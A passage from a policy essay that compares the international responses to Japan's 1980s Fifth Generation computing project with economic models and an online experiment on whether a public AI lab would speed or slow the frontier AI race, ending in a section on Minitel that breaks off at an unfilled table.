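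Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, presents Feigenbaum as the main figure in this. In the 1950s and 1960s, American researchers had won military funding by promising machines that would soon think. By the early 1970s the machines had not appeared, and the Pentagon's research agency, later called DARPA, cut the funding. Feigenbaum specialised in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and the Japanese had based their plan loosely on his work. In an invited speech at the 1981 conference, he praised the project and called for more international collaboration. When he got home, he toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about the project.

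In 1983 Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*. They argued that knowledge was replacing material resources as the source of national wealth, and that Japan, which had few natural resources, had to try to dominate the new industry. They wanted the United States to start its own large project, which they called essential to national defence.

Garvey's central point is that a threat can raise money when a promise no longer can. An official who has heard too many promises about AI may refuse to fund another, but may still pay if there is even a small chance that a rival will succeed. Joseph Weizenbaum, an AI researcher and critic of the field, pointed out in his review of the book at the time that leading American researchers had made much the same claims about their own machines 25 years earlier.

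Feigenbaum later said that the book "definitely helped sell" the American programme. But some of Garvey's account is too simple. In *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, Gaines found a commercial reason for the project. Chip factories would soon produce more than professional users could buy, so manufacturers needed computers easy enough for everyone to use. The Japanese companies' disappointment also suggests they had hoped for something to sell. An open project can still worry competitors, especially when the ministry behind it is famous for building up export industries.

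Some of the alarm was about a different MITI project, started in January 1982, to build very fast computers for scientific calculation. These would compete directly with American supercomputers. Gaines complained that much of the press had treated the two projects as one.

### The programmes that followed

*Project START*, an article in the computing journal Communications of the ACM, describes three of the four main programmes below as responses to "Japan's challenge". The exception is Strategic Computing, which has the best-documented history of the four.

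| Programme | When it was decided | Budget | Stated link to Japan | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing, United States | December 1983 | $1 billion over ten years | A main argument to Congress | Cold War rearmament; researchers short of money |
| MCC, American companies | 1982–83 | $300 million over eight years | Founders feared Japanese competition | Rivalry in chips; high cost of research |
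| Alvey, Britain | April 1983 | £350 million over five years | Ministers set up its committee in response | Scattered funding; poor links between universities and industry |
| ESPRIT, European Community | February 1984 | About $1.5 billion over five years | Observers called it a response | Wish for European cooperation and common standards |

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) traces the American programme of the same name to Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office. Kahn thought that chips, parallel computers and AI were all ready for rapid progress and that researchers had too little money. He suggested a large new programme in the autumn of 1981, and by coincidence Japan announced its own that same autumn. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, did not think the Japanese project was a major threat, but he saw that it could help him get money from Congress.

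DARPA justified the programme differently in each draft. In September 1982 Kahn defended the budget by citing competition with Japan, which he said planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology. He asked for up to $225 million a year, about six times what the Japanese project would spend in an average year. By May 1983 the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the rival. The final plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), begins with "critical problems in defense".

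Cooper and Kahn came back from Japan convinced that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong technical path, but Cooper still used Japan to persuade Congress. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted, and he said he had gone there specifically to collect material for the argument. Congress needed little persuading, and Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, accused the administration of ignoring the Japanese threat and recommended spending much more than the $50 million Cooper wanted for the first year.

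Unlike the Japanese project, the American response had a military purpose. Cooper believed Congress would pay only for concrete uses, so the plan promised a self-driving reconnaissance vehicle, an automated assistant for pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group formed over fears of nuclear war, warned that the vehicle could soon become a robot tank.

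Cooper and his superior had commissioned an expert study of the military uses. The study endorsed them, but two members, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, doubted that AI was ready. The chairman reported in December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the money. Roland and Shiman don't blame Japan for this order of events, and defence programmes often start before the experts have finished. But people who believed the country was falling behind had little reason to wait.

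**MCC.** Companies founded and paid for the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, so it was not strictly a response programme. Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, had warned company presidents about the Japanese plan. Partly because of him, William Norris, the chairman of Control Data, brought 18 industry leaders together in early 1982. Companies that normally competed agreed to share researchers, and those that funded a project got exclusive use of its patents for three years.

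American firms had been reluctant to do research together because they might be prosecuted for restricting competition. In 1984 Congress changed the law to reduce that risk, and by 1991 companies had registered more than 173 research consortia. The change was probably one of the most lasting American responses to Japanese competition, though the Fifth Generation project was only one part of that competition.

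Britain's Alvey programme has the clearest link to Japan. In July 1982 an industry minister told Parliament that the term "fifth generation" came from Japan and that Britain supported such work in "a rather fragmentary way", according to Hansard (1982), the official record of debates. He had therefore appointed a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom, who described its purpose in the title of his article, *UK response to the 'fifth generation'* (Alvey, 1983). The committee reported in October 1982, a year after the Tokyo conference.

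The government accepted the committee's general plan the following April, but not its proposal that the state cover 90% of the cost of some projects. Hansard (1983) records that the government would instead pay half the cost of all industrial work, so that companies would remain committed to it. Elektor's *Computers of tomorrow* (1986) gives the resulting split as £200 million from the government and £150 million from industry.

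Margaret Thatcher's government generally wanted the state to withdraw from markets, and *Policy-making in information technology* (Keliher, 1987) set out to explain why it made an exception for the Alvey programme. The Japanese announcement is part of the answer, because officials who already wanted a programme could now point to Japan's. But The Scientist's *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration* also describes how the Alvey committee's report overcame years of deadlock between government departments and hostility between university and industrial researchers.

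ESPRIT, the European Community's programme, has a weaker link to the Japanese project. CORDIS's *European programme (EEC) for research and development in information technologies (ESPRIT), 1984-1988* lists the programme's aims as giving European industry the technology it would need in the 1990s, encouraging companies to cooperate and preparing international standards. Treleaven thought the Japanese project had changed how European governments organised research. He wrote that before the Tokyo conference, companies and universities had little contact even within one country and almost none across borders.

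The dates cast doubt on Garvey's claim that the large American budget inspired ESPRIT's even larger one. Veronesi (1983), a report for the European Parliament, shows that the Commission's proposal was complete by 20 June 1983. Cooper had first presented Strategic Computing to Congress only about two months earlier, and DARPA did not finish its plan until October. The American programme may have helped ESPRIT later, when European governments were still arguing about money. Hansard (1983) records that in December they had settled how to manage ESPRIT but not how to finance it. They adopted it on 28 February 1984, according to the *Council Decision of 11 April 1988* (Council of the European Communities, 1988).

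### Governments reacted to an announcement

ICOT's first machine, a single-processor workstation, began running in December 1983. By then, MCC had opened, Alvey was under way and Congress was approving Strategic Computing. ESPRIT followed two months later. Nobody making these decisions could have known how well the parallel machines would work, because ICOT had not built them yet.

Japan had also spent very little. The project's first three years, which ended in March 1985, cost about 8 billion yen, or $62 million at Ishikawa's exchange rate. The four foreign programmes had a combined budget of about $3.3 billion, eight times what the Japanese project would cost over its whole life. MCC alone spent about as much per year as the Japanese project did. These comparisons are rough because exchange rates changed greatly and some of the foreign money came from industry.

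A public programme can intensify a race even if it fails. Rival governments acted on the Fifth Generation announcement long before there were any results, and the project's later failure to win customers could not undo their decisions.

### Would the money have come anyway?

Some of the American spending on computing would probably have happened without the Fifth Generation project. The Pentagon began a programme to improve its computer chips in 1979. In the summer of 1981, before the Tokyo conference, its science advisers ranked the technologies most likely to transform American weapons. Roland and Shiman report that machine intelligence came eighth out of 17, but *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020) places AI second. Either way, the Pentagon was already interested in AI. Ronald Reagan was also planning to double the defence budget.

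Roland and Shiman identify four causes of Strategic Computing: Reagan's rearmament, the Japanese project, DARPA researchers' belief that the technology was ready, and the partnership between Kahn and Cooper. They think it is futile to guess what would have happened without any one of them. That is too cautious, because the documents at least show what each cause contributed. Kahn wanted a programme regardless of what Japan did, so the Japanese announcement can't have given him the idea, but it did make Congress willing to pay for the programme, and perhaps to pay more.

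Feigenbaum's book also cannot have prompted Kahn's plan or the companies' agreement to found MCC, because both came before its publication in 1983. His earlier talks may have helped spread the alarm, but the book's main effect was on Congress.

Without the Japanese project, Britain might have continued with scattered grants for years, since the minister's explanation for appointing the committee began with Japan. ESPRIT would probably have happened in some form anyway, because its stated aims addressed long-standing European problems. The Japanese announcement probably affected when governments acted, how much they spent and how they described their plans more than whether they funded computing research at all.

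### Did the responses speed up AI?

Government responses to the Fifth Generation project sped up parts of computing more than AI as a whole. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme never produced the general machine intelligence it had promised. Its researchers could not build an expert system that worked across different subjects, and computer vision was so difficult that DARPA cancelled the self-driving vehicle. The speech recognition work met or exceeded its goals. A planning tool called DART helped to organise transport for the 1991 Gulf War, and its supporters said this alone justified everything the programme had spent on AI.

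The programme's most visible success was in parallel computing. DARPA bought early machines with many processors and gave them to researchers, which helped convince the industry that such computers were practical. The machines were still hard to program, and Thinking Machines, one of the main suppliers, filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Roland and Shiman report that the American lead over Japan in AI and software grew during the programme, but they also credit many other programmes and companies.

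The alarm over the Fifth Generation project may even have slowed AI later. A field that raises money by exaggerating a threat can lose support when the threat proves smaller than claimed and the field's own work disappoints. Expert systems disappointed their buyers in the late 1980s, and interest in AI fell again. General budget cuts reduced Strategic Computing's funding, and DARPA gradually turned to faster scientific computers.

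This result is less reassuring for frontier AI than it looks. Nobody in the 1980s knew how to turn a billion dollars into machine intelligence, but developers now know that more computing power and data usually produce a stronger model. A response programme today would therefore be more likely to produce the abilities people worry about.

### Why Quaero caused so little alarm

As far as the evidence shows, Quaero provoked no comparable response from other governments, and the United States started no programme to defend Google. The differences between Quaero and the Fifth Generation project suggest what makes such a response likely.

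Japanese companies had already taken markets from American makers of cars and memory chips, and Gaines thought this record made people believe Japan's plans for computers. *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) begins by observing that Japan had replaced the Soviet Union as the world's second industrial power. France and Germany were also rich, but neither had a company that had recently overtaken an American rival in software.

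Alarm about the Japanese project could also support requests for money. Feigenbaum's field needed a sponsor, Cooper needed votes in Congress, and British officials needed a reason to end their deadlock. Google, by contrast, was growing fast in 2005 and did not need public funding, so it had nothing to gain by persuading Congress that Quaero was dangerous.

It also helped that Japan's aims were broad enough to frighten many kinds of people. A computer that could reason might matter to generals, factory owners and banks, while a search engine for pictures and sound mainly threatened other search engines. Kahn also had a proposal ready when the money became available. Without one, Congress might have worried about Japan but done little.

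*"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* (Garvey, 2020) compares the 1980s with the present rivalry between the United States and China. China fits these conditions much better than any European project does. Its developers are only months behind the leading American ones, and American companies and agencies can already cite them when asking for money or fewer restrictions. A European lab well behind the frontier would add little to American alarm. Smaller powers might respond to it more readily, because their researchers could point to a neighbour's new lab when asking for their own.

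In Japan, the hope that openness would reassure other governments failed. ICOT published its work and welcomed foreigners, yet the man who did most to present it as a threat had been an invited speaker at its launch. EFAI's founders may have the same hope for open science and non-profit status. Openness gives rivals better information, but someone who needs a budget can still use the project as a warning. Leaders make this easier when they announce a public lab by saying that they want to win a race.

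## Whether a public developer would slow or speed the AI race

Governments reacted to the Fifth Generation project long before they knew whether it would work. Private AI developers watch their competitors even more closely, so a public lab could change how fast they work and how much they test.

A public developer can play three roles in the AI race. It can be one more racer, trying to build the strongest model as soon as possible. It can be a cautious entrant that puts safety ahead of arriving first. Or it can replace several private labs, most likely because a government merges them into one project. A developer's role depends on its conduct and can change, as when a cautious entrant wins a bigger budget by promising to catch up and so becomes one more racer.

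EFAI and South Korea's frontier programme would each add a developer to those already competing, and none of the public projects of 2026 would replace a leading lab. No public lab has yet competed at the frontier, so the evidence on how one would affect the race comes mostly from economic models and one online experiment.

### More developers, less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed makes a firm more likely to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. In the model, when the same resources are split among more firms, each firm spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

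The model also has a critical market size, below which firms expect to gain from reaching AGI even after allowing for the danger. In larger markets, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

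More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They can also reduce the risk when there are few firms, by allowing more safety work, but they increase it when there are many. Governments that give computing time to private champions should therefore consider how many rivals those champions have.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that cautious public entry can improve welfare "in some environments". According to UChicago Harris, a government project that put safety first could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful. The finding doesn't support a public lab that races, because such a lab would act like another private firm. UChicago Harris also says Switzerland is pursuing a similar model. If that means Apertus, the comparison is weak, because Apertus doesn't compete with the frontier labs.

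In other models too, danger alone doesn't stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) identifies a "suicide region" in which firms deploy as fast as they can despite expecting a loss. Firms have less incentive to deploy first if they are liable for the harm or share the prize. RAND models the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by accelerating, no matter what the other does, and concludes that the race will continue until the sides have some way to coordinate.

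Polborn (2025) reached a different result. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and further competitors make everyone somewhat less reckless. All competitors end up at the same level of activity, and only the most reckless one determines which levels are possible. If the model is right, adding a public lab to an existing race does little harm, but the lab's caution also does little to make the race safer.

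Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can lead some firms to deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, and others to hold back so that a rival discovers the dangers for them. A public lab that tested new systems openly might encourage more firms to hold back. Premature deployment is more likely when firms' technologies are similar, which is an argument for EFAI's and SPRIND's interest in new kinds of model, whatever their commercial prospects.

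### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster competing labs move than they would under a common rule. Its model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI systems more capable. Slower progress gives safety researchers more time to learn, but it also prolongs the risk from systems that are already dangerous.

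Labs hurry more than the industry as a whole would want for two reasons. The first lab to finish is more likely to win a commercial prize, such as market leadership, so a lab that speeds up reduces its rivals' chances. A catastrophe at any lab would also ruin all of them, but each lab considers only the harm to itself.

Gan expresses this as a hurdle, the reduction in danger that would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay:

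Common rule for all labs: r

Racing lab: Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much the labs prefer earlier profits. κ measures how strongly an earlier finish improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value.

The racing formula comes from comparing one lab's costs and gains. A lab that finishes a month sooner gains r from earlier profits and κ(N − 1)π/N from better odds, but it counts only 1/N of the danger that would be added if every lab hurried equally. Multiplying the total gain by N gives the hurdle.

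With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, κ of 0.075 and π of 0.5, the racing hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Gan measures danger by adding up the monthly rate of catastrophe over the whole period, and a total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. A racing lab would delay another month only if doing so cut that total by at least 0.083, whereas under a common rule the industry would delay for a cut of 0.0025.

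| Situation in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs, no advantage in being first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
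| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

These figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability, and chose κ to match that assumption. The model therefore shows how large the reward for being first would have to be to explain such a race, but it can't show that labs are racing.

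Gan also tested a lower chance of catastrophe at full speed, 25%, which the common rule reduced to about 4%. The prize then accounts for less of the gap between racing and coordination, an average of 44% compared with 65% in the main case. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ makes labs choose the assumed racing speed. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 5% to 10%, although Gan argues that the chance should be higher for a takeoff at full speed than in general.

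A new public lab that races would make the race worse in the main version of this model, because a fourth lab raises the hurdle from 8.3% to 10.6%. That version keeps the industry's total danger fixed when all labs move at the same speed, so each lab's share of it shrinks as others join. Gan also tested a version in which each new lab adds its own danger. In that version, a fourth lab makes the others race slightly less hard, but total risk still rises.

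### Can one cautious lab slow the others?

Gan finds that if one of the three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the improvement from a rule that binds all three.

Even this overstates what a new public lab could do. Most of the improvement comes from the restrained lab itself, which stops adding much danger. If its rivals had not reacted, the chance would still have fallen to about 61%, so their reaction accounts for only about four of the 18 percentage points. A cautious public lab that joined three private ones wouldn't replace any of them, so it could reduce the danger only through their reactions.

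Rivals may not slow down at all. UChicago Harris reports that when one company convincingly commits to caution, its competitors should respond by slowing too. In Gan's model, a small step towards caution has this effect only if

Π/B > N(N − 2)

where Π is the value of the prize and B is what each lab's business is worth without it. With two labs, the rival always slows. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times B, and with four, more than eight times. Below that level, rivals see a better chance of winning and speed up. A commitment to caution is therefore most useful when there are few competitors, and frontier AI already has at least three strong American developers, with Chinese ones close behind.

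A public lab might do more to slow the race by reducing the prize for finishing first. If it gave away a model nearly as good as the leader's, companies would pay less for the leader's model. In Gan's model, when the prize is halved from 50% to 25% of industry value, three racing labs devote only 8% of their computing power to capability, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. The public model would have to be good enough for customers to switch, and Chinese open-weight models already push prices down somewhat. Giving away a frontier model would also bring the risks of open weights.

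Governments could instead set a rule for everyone. The most prominent recent agreement in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. As Gan describes it, each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development.

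Gan concludes that a public developer won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from moving faster. But audits could make companies spend more on safety. If every lab raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the labs would respond by putting more into capability too. A common rule with the same safety spending would cut the chance to 4%.

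A common rule could also conflict with competition law, because rivals who meet to agree on a research pace may be tempted to also discuss prices or output. A government that owns a lab can set that lab's pace immediately, but it would still need a law or an agreement to bind other labs.

### Publishing everything at once

Gan finds that open science could slow a race, although it might seem likely to speed one up. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead of the others, so none would gain by hurrying. Each lab's research would also advance the whole industry, so each would have to consider all the danger it added. In theory, labs would then slow to the same pace as under a common rule.

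This result requires every lab to publish. If EFAI publishes its methods while private labs keep theirs secret, the private labs can use EFAI's research and still compete for the prize. Even if every lab publishes, a delay of a few months before publication gives each one a head start, and foreign rivals can read the papers too.

A public lab that is the only one publishing its research should therefore treat capability and safety findings differently. If a slow public lab promises to publish both, it could speed up its faster rivals, because a cheaper way to train a powerful model helps every developer move faster. Publishing better ways to detect dangerous behaviour helps them all avoid accidents. The distinction is not always clear, since a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more useful to customers.

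### When a leader can afford to wait

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one level of research and keeps to it, but real developers can change their plans when a rival slows down. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this by modelling two firms that can race, pause or do anything in between at any time. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed, g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm passes the threshold, and the danger can grow as that firm moves further beyond it.

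A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. If λ summarises how dangerous it is for both firms to race from the safety threshold, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that start level cannot keep to the safe pace, because either would gain by racing.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint can both last.
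- If λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint can last, but a race in which both firms always go at full speed cannot.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. With a danger of 0.9, both firms would be better off if both held back, but neither can bring that about alone. A leader that slows down while its rival races, and then has to race anyway, earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, and that small loss is enough to keep the race going.

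Greater danger makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model, while in other models firms race even towards disaster. This is partly because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see and respond to each other's actions. When each firm makes a single decision in advance, a cautious firm cannot reward a rival's caution or punish its haste.

When restraint works, the leader pauses or keeps to the safe pace, while the follower races until it has caught up. The follower's haste adds no danger in this model, because only the most capable AI system can cause a disaster. It also shortens the leader's wait.

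A public lab that starts behind has a better argument for speed than national pride. If it hurried to catch up and then stopped, it could be part of a safe outcome, provided the leader was willing to wait and believed the lab would stop. The leader would also have to be close enough to the safety threshold, since otherwise it would lose too much by waiting.

The lab's distance behind the leader also matters. In the numerical example, the leader waits for a follower that is 0.1 units behind, where one unit is the progress a firm makes at full speed in one period. The same equations imply that once the gap exceeds about 0.3 units, the leader does worse by waiting immediately than by racing forever. The leader therefore has little reason to wait for a follower that is both slow and far behind.

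The two models differ most on where danger comes from. Fudenberg and Koh assume it depends only on the leading AI model, so a weaker public one adds none, while Gan assumes every lab's AI models add danger. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption fits a risk that appears only with the newest abilities, and Gan's fits risks that grow with the number of developers, such as thieves stealing an AI model or a lab losing control of one that other developers would have handled better.

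Secrecy makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If firms see each other's new capabilities only after a delay of L, a firm that breaks an agreement to go slowly can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices, where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If g is one half, a six-month delay allows a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. A public lab could let outsiders inspect its unreleased models, but that solves only half the problem if private rivals still hide theirs. A public lab that does military work would probably hide more than its private rivals.

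A public lab well behind the leaders could also help by speeding up safety research. This would raise g, which lowers both cutoffs and makes restraint possible at lower levels of danger. In Gan's model, though, labs respond to more productive safety research by racing faster, which cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain. They are still safer overall, so safety research is worth funding under either model.

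### How people behaved when they fell behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. The researchers recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to run a company developing a technology. The main analysis covers 338 people.

In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward by one step, or unsafe development, which moved it by one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward. The game lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, but a winner who had played unsafely might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

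The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development no less often than those facing 60%. People's general appetite for risk, measured in a separate test, didn't predict their choices either.

The title's claim about falling behind comes from later, exploratory analysis. After two safe choices, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose unsafe development. This relationship was barely statistically significant when the analysis controlled for each player's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (p = 0.113). But among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those further ahead were estimated to be more likely to make another.

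The evidence that players copied their opponents is stronger. In the most detailed analyses, players had more than 80% higher odds of making an unsafe choice if their opponent had made one in the previous round, with p-values of 0.001 and 0.002. This link may not be simply causal, because both players were responding to everything that had happened earlier in the game.

The rules also limited setbacks to players who won or tied, so someone far behind had little to fear from playing unsafely. In AI, a weaker lab's accident could still hurt its own users and staff, and a catastrophe could hurt everyone. The experiment had no such shared risk, no regulators and no ministers, and its players ran imaginary companies for a few minutes.

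The experiment is a reason for caution about the incentives of a public lab that starts behind, but it is weak evidence of what would happen. The lab resembles a losing player only if its managers gain by catching up and lose little from an accident, and the safeguards discussed earlier could change both conditions. Since players copied one another, how private rivals behave may also influence the lab more than how far behind them it is.

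### One Western project instead of several

A public developer would affect the race between companies most by replacing them. In Gan's formula, a single lab has no rival to beat and bears all the danger itself, so it faces the same hurdle as it would under a common rule. This applies only if no one outside the merger is racing.

Suppose that three American labs and one Chinese lab are level. Merging the American labs turns a race of four into a race of two, which in Gan's main figures cuts the chance of catastrophe from 81% to 53%. This is a large improvement, but 53% is still far above the 6% that the common rule achieves. The calculation also assumes that the merged lab has no more computing power than each of the old ones had, although combining their chips would be one of the main reasons to merge them.

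Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) explains why merging American AI projects could either speed or slow the race. A merged project might move faster and gain a bigger lead over China, which would make it easier to pause when the work becomes dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own labs, trying harder to steal the American models or even blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Bureaucracy could also slow the merged project. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to order a pause.

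Japan's Fifth Generation project led other governments to start their own computing programmes in the 1980s. China could plausibly react in a similar way to a merger of America's leading AI labs, which would be far more alarming than the Japanese project was.

Having several labs may also be safer than it seems. They have reasons to examine one another's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible and sell products that customers can trust. Governments can regulate private labs to reduce the worst effects of competition, so competition between them need not become an uncontrolled race. However, a single project might be easier to protect against theft because it has fewer systems to defend, although it would attract more determined thieves.

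Researchers at Forethought think a single project is probably a bad idea, mainly because it would concentrate too much power. Fewer outsiders would know enough to expose wrongdoing, the project would be close to the government, and a small group might use it to seize control. The researchers are very uncertain about this and advise against confidence on either side. Their doubts about how a single project would affect the race are convincing, since the benefit at home is fairly clear but the reaction abroad could cancel it.

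No current European plan would bring the benefits of such a merger. A project that absorbed Mistral and Europe's smaller labs would have little effect on the number of labs competing at the frontier, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers would keep competing as before.

### Leaders who want to accelerate

Political statements about European AI fit a public developer that would join the race better than one that would proceed cautiously. At the Paris conference in December 2026, Macron said that Europeans had no choice but "to accelerate on this road", according to Hürriyet Daily News. According to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026), the aim was to keep up with the United States and China. The French presidency also published a joint appeal, Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026), whose full title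 includes the phrase "leadership and competitiveness".

Much of the work Macron was promoting would not advance the frontier. BMW, Siemens and Mistral plan AI models for designing and testing vehicles, and Airbus and Mistral want to use AI to develop cleaner aircraft. Mistral and the chip equipment maker ASML also plan new computing capacity for "cutting-edge AI models", which is much closer to what the leading labs do. Speeding up the vehicle and aircraft projects would do little to speed up the race that worries safety researchers.

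EFAI's emphasis on research, repeated in the full title of Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), would still allow it to enter the race cautiously, but Macron's speech at the same conference suggested a less cautious approach.

Some private developers now sound more cautious than the politicians. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. These statements don't show that their companies will slow down on their own. As Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris, a firm may want rules for the whole industry because such rules would let it be careful without falling behind.

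A public lab could help an agreement to pause AI development by being an early and credible participant. Its founders would have to state in advance what would make the lab pause, let outsiders verify that it had paused, and protect its budget in the meantime. A leader who has promised to win the race would find each of these commitments harder to defend to voters.

### The same lab at three distances

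Gan's model does not include a public lab, but its formula for the prize can show how much distance matters. Imagine that three private labs are level and a public lab joins them, finishing d months later than they do. Its chance of winning the prize is

e^(−κd) ÷ (3 + e^(−κd))

If a lab's chance of winning is p and the prize is worth three times its other business, as in Gan's main case, then finishing a month sooner raises its expected value, through better odds alone, by

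3κp(1 − p) ÷ (3p + 1)

The table uses Gan's fitted κ of 0.075, so it depends on the same assumptions as the earlier figures.

| When the public lab finishes | Its chance of the prize | Its gain from finishing a month sooner | Each private lab's gain from finishing a month sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level with the others | 25% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| One year later | 12% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Three years later | 2% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

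Without the public lab, each private lab would gain 2.5% by finishing a month sooner. Adding the public lab barely changes that figure, however far it is from the private labs, because they are already racing one another. Claims that a public lab would speed them up or slow them down therefore depend on some other mechanism, such as a smaller prize, an agreement or pressure from governments.

A public lab would have the most ways to affect the race if it were at the frontier. It could give away its model, which would reduce the gains from winning, and other leading labs could not ignore its position on how fast they should all move. It could also do the most harm there, because if it raced like the others, it would add another source of danger and might be the first to build a model that nobody knows how to control.

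A lab that is a year behind has less to gain commercially from hurrying, but its ministry may care more about the gap than about commercial gain. Managers would then be under pressure to shorten testing, a worry the experiment weakly supports. The lab could still matter to a leading lab that was willing to wait for it.

If the lab were three years behind, it would have almost no chance of winning the prize and little direct influence on the leaders' speed. Its most useful contribution would be safety research that the leading labs could use.

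## What Minitel let the French state control

A public lab that is too far behind to affect the race between developers could still give its government control over an AI system that many people use. Of the three programmes that critics cite, Minitel is the best guide to how valuable such control is. Millions of people used it, and France's telephone authority decided which companies could offer services on it, what they could charge and when to disconnect them.

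### Free terminals on a public network

In the 1970s France had fewer than 7 million telephone lines for 47 million people, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel*, a 2017 article by the media scholars Julien Mailland and Kevin Driscoll. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing secured 100 billion francs to modernise the network, as Technics History's *The Era of Fragmentation, Part 3* recounts. The telephone authority, the DGT (France Télécom from 1988), then wanted new services for its new lines. Britain had announced systems for showing pages of text on television screens, and the DGT did not want to use a British standard.

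*The Computerization of Society*, a 1978 government report by the finance inspectors Simon Nora and Alain Minc, gave the project a larger purpose. They predicted that computing would spread from large organisations to the whole population. American companies dominated the industry, so France risked depending on them for something everyone would need. Nora and Minc wanted the state to build national data networks on which businesses could offer services. According to Technics History, without the report the French system might have stayed as small as Britain's Prestel, which never reached 100,000 subscribers.

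People had no reason to join a network without services, and companies had no reason to build services for a network without users. The DGT got round this by ordering millions of terminals from French manufacturers and giving them free to telephone subscribers. It said it would recover the cost by printing fewer telephone directories and carrying more traffic. The first service was an electronic directory, so every household had a use for the terminal.

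To reach another service, the user dialled a number such as 3615 and typed a short code. The call went over the ordinary telephone line to a gateway, a computer in the local exchange. The gateway then connected the user to a server, which a private company usually ran. This connection used Transpac, a public data network that had started in 1978. The DGT controlled Transpac and the main directory computers (Hart, 1988, *The Teletel/Minitel System in France*).

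Minitel grew for ten years and then slowly declined. Most of the table's figures up to 1997 come from the OECD's *L'expérience française du Minitel* (1998), and the number of services in 1983 comes from Technics History. The figures for 2000 come from the government's answer to Mexandeau's parliamentary question, *Minitel*.

| Year | Terminals | Services | Users | Hours on services, excluding the directory |
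|---|---|---|---|---|
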